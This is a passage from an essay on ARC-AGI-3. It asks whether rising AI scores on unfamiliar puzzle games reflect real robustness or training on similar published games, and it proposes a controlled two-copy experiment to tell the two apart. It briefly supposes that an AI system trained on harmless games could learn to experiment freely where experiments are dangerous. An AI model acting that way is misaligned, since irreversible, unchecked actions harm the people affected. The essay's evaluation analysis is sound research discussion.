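ARC-AGI-3 already meets part of the proposal, since it gives the player no rules or demonstrations. But its games do not overturn a rule the player has relied on, so they do not test whether the player can notice that a trusted model has stopped working and stop acting on it. The delivery robot needs this ability when the canal path freezes, and a perfect score on games with stable rules is little evidence that the robot has it.

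A game in which anything could change would not be a useful test of intelligence. If a chess rook's new move were unrelated to anything the player had seen, intelligence would not help the player guess it. The designer therefore has to keep some things stable, and that choice limits how unfamiliar the changes can be.

### Robustness as a by-product, or wider training

The rise in ARC scores has two plausible explanations, which have different implications for the claim that machine learning has a blind spot.

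On one account, larger models and longer reasoning produced robustness that was not part of any formal problem statement. Developers trained these models to predict text and earn rewards on chosen tasks, yet the models can work out the rules of a game they have never seen. Lehman and colleagues thought it optimistic to expect this as a by-product of methods that assume a closed world. They granted that reasoning might help, but doubted that it would be enough, because people can reason carefully and still ignore what they do not know. Astra's results are evidence that reasoning and memory help more than Lehman and colleagues expected. If closed-world training can produce such abilities, the assumptions in the formalism matter less than these researchers suppose.

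The other account is that developers now train models on a wider range of tasks, so fewer tasks are new to them. ARC Prize published some of its games, so since March anyone has been able to study the format and build thousands of similar games. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump in July, but The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. On this account, a model playing a hidden game is like the meta-learning robot that identifies which kind of town it is in and applies what it learned in training.

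The scores of smaller models give this some support. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. All three benchmarks are supposed to test the ability to work out new rules, and a model that had this general ability should not score so much lower on the newest. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require memory and long plans, which a small model may lack, so the difference is weak evidence at best.

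The achievement would still have value if it came from wide training. The people whom ARC Prize tested had experience of doors, keys and probably video games, and Karve's bacteria resisted a new antibiotic with pumps that their ancestors had used for other purposes. Robustness always has a source, and the source matters less than whether the robustness extends beyond the situations that the training was meant to cover.

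Lehman and colleagues warn that training can make matters worse outside that range. They cite the 2007 mortgage crisis. Financial firms had relied on models that assumed high-risk borrowers would not all default together, and they reduced the risks they had measured while taking on more unmeasured risk. Similarly, an AI system that practises thousands of harmless games could learn to experiment freely, even where experiments are dangerous.

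### A test that would separate them

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training two copies of one model, one with many interactive puzzle games and the other with none. After training, an independent team would secretly devise two sets of tests, one of new puzzle games and one of tasks in a format that no developer had trained for. People would attempt the same tasks, so that researchers did not blame novelty for failures caused by difficulty.

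Suppose the practised copy scores 95 per cent on the new games. If the other copy scores 90, practice added little, and the ability probably came from scale and reasoning. If it scores 20, the ability came mostly from practice. Testing both copies on the unfamiliar format would show how far either kind of ability extends. If the practised copy did worse than the other copy on that format, that would support the warning about overconfidence.

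Some tasks should allow mistakes that the system cannot undo, and the system should be able to stop or ask for help. Otherwise the test would again reward boldness without measuring whether the system fails gracefully. The test would also need many tasks. With only 50, a system that can solve 80 per cent of such tasks will usually score between about 69 and 91 per cent.

Even a clear failure would not prove that formal problem statements were to blame, because any method might have failed. To test whether they were, researchers would have to use the same amount of computing on an alternative and compare the two on the secret tasks. One alternative is a varied population of systems from which those that handle surprises badly are eliminated.

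Each task would be useful only once, because after the team published it, developers could train on similar tasks and the format would become a known unknown. This has already happened to ARC-AGI-3. Its hidden games may still contain rules that no model has encountered, but developers know that each will be a turn-based puzzle with a goal to discover. ARC Prize plans for this by replacing its benchmarks as AI improves, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation.

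Lehman and colleagues ask how anyone could measure robustness to events that no one can fully anticipate. One partial answer is for an examiner to test a system on events that its developer did not anticipate, but this covers only surprises that the examiner can imagine. To go further, researchers could freeze a system for a year and then test it on the software, customs and hazards that have appeared since. That would be closer to how evolution tests organisms, but the system would probably be obsolete by the time it was tested. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness in about six months.
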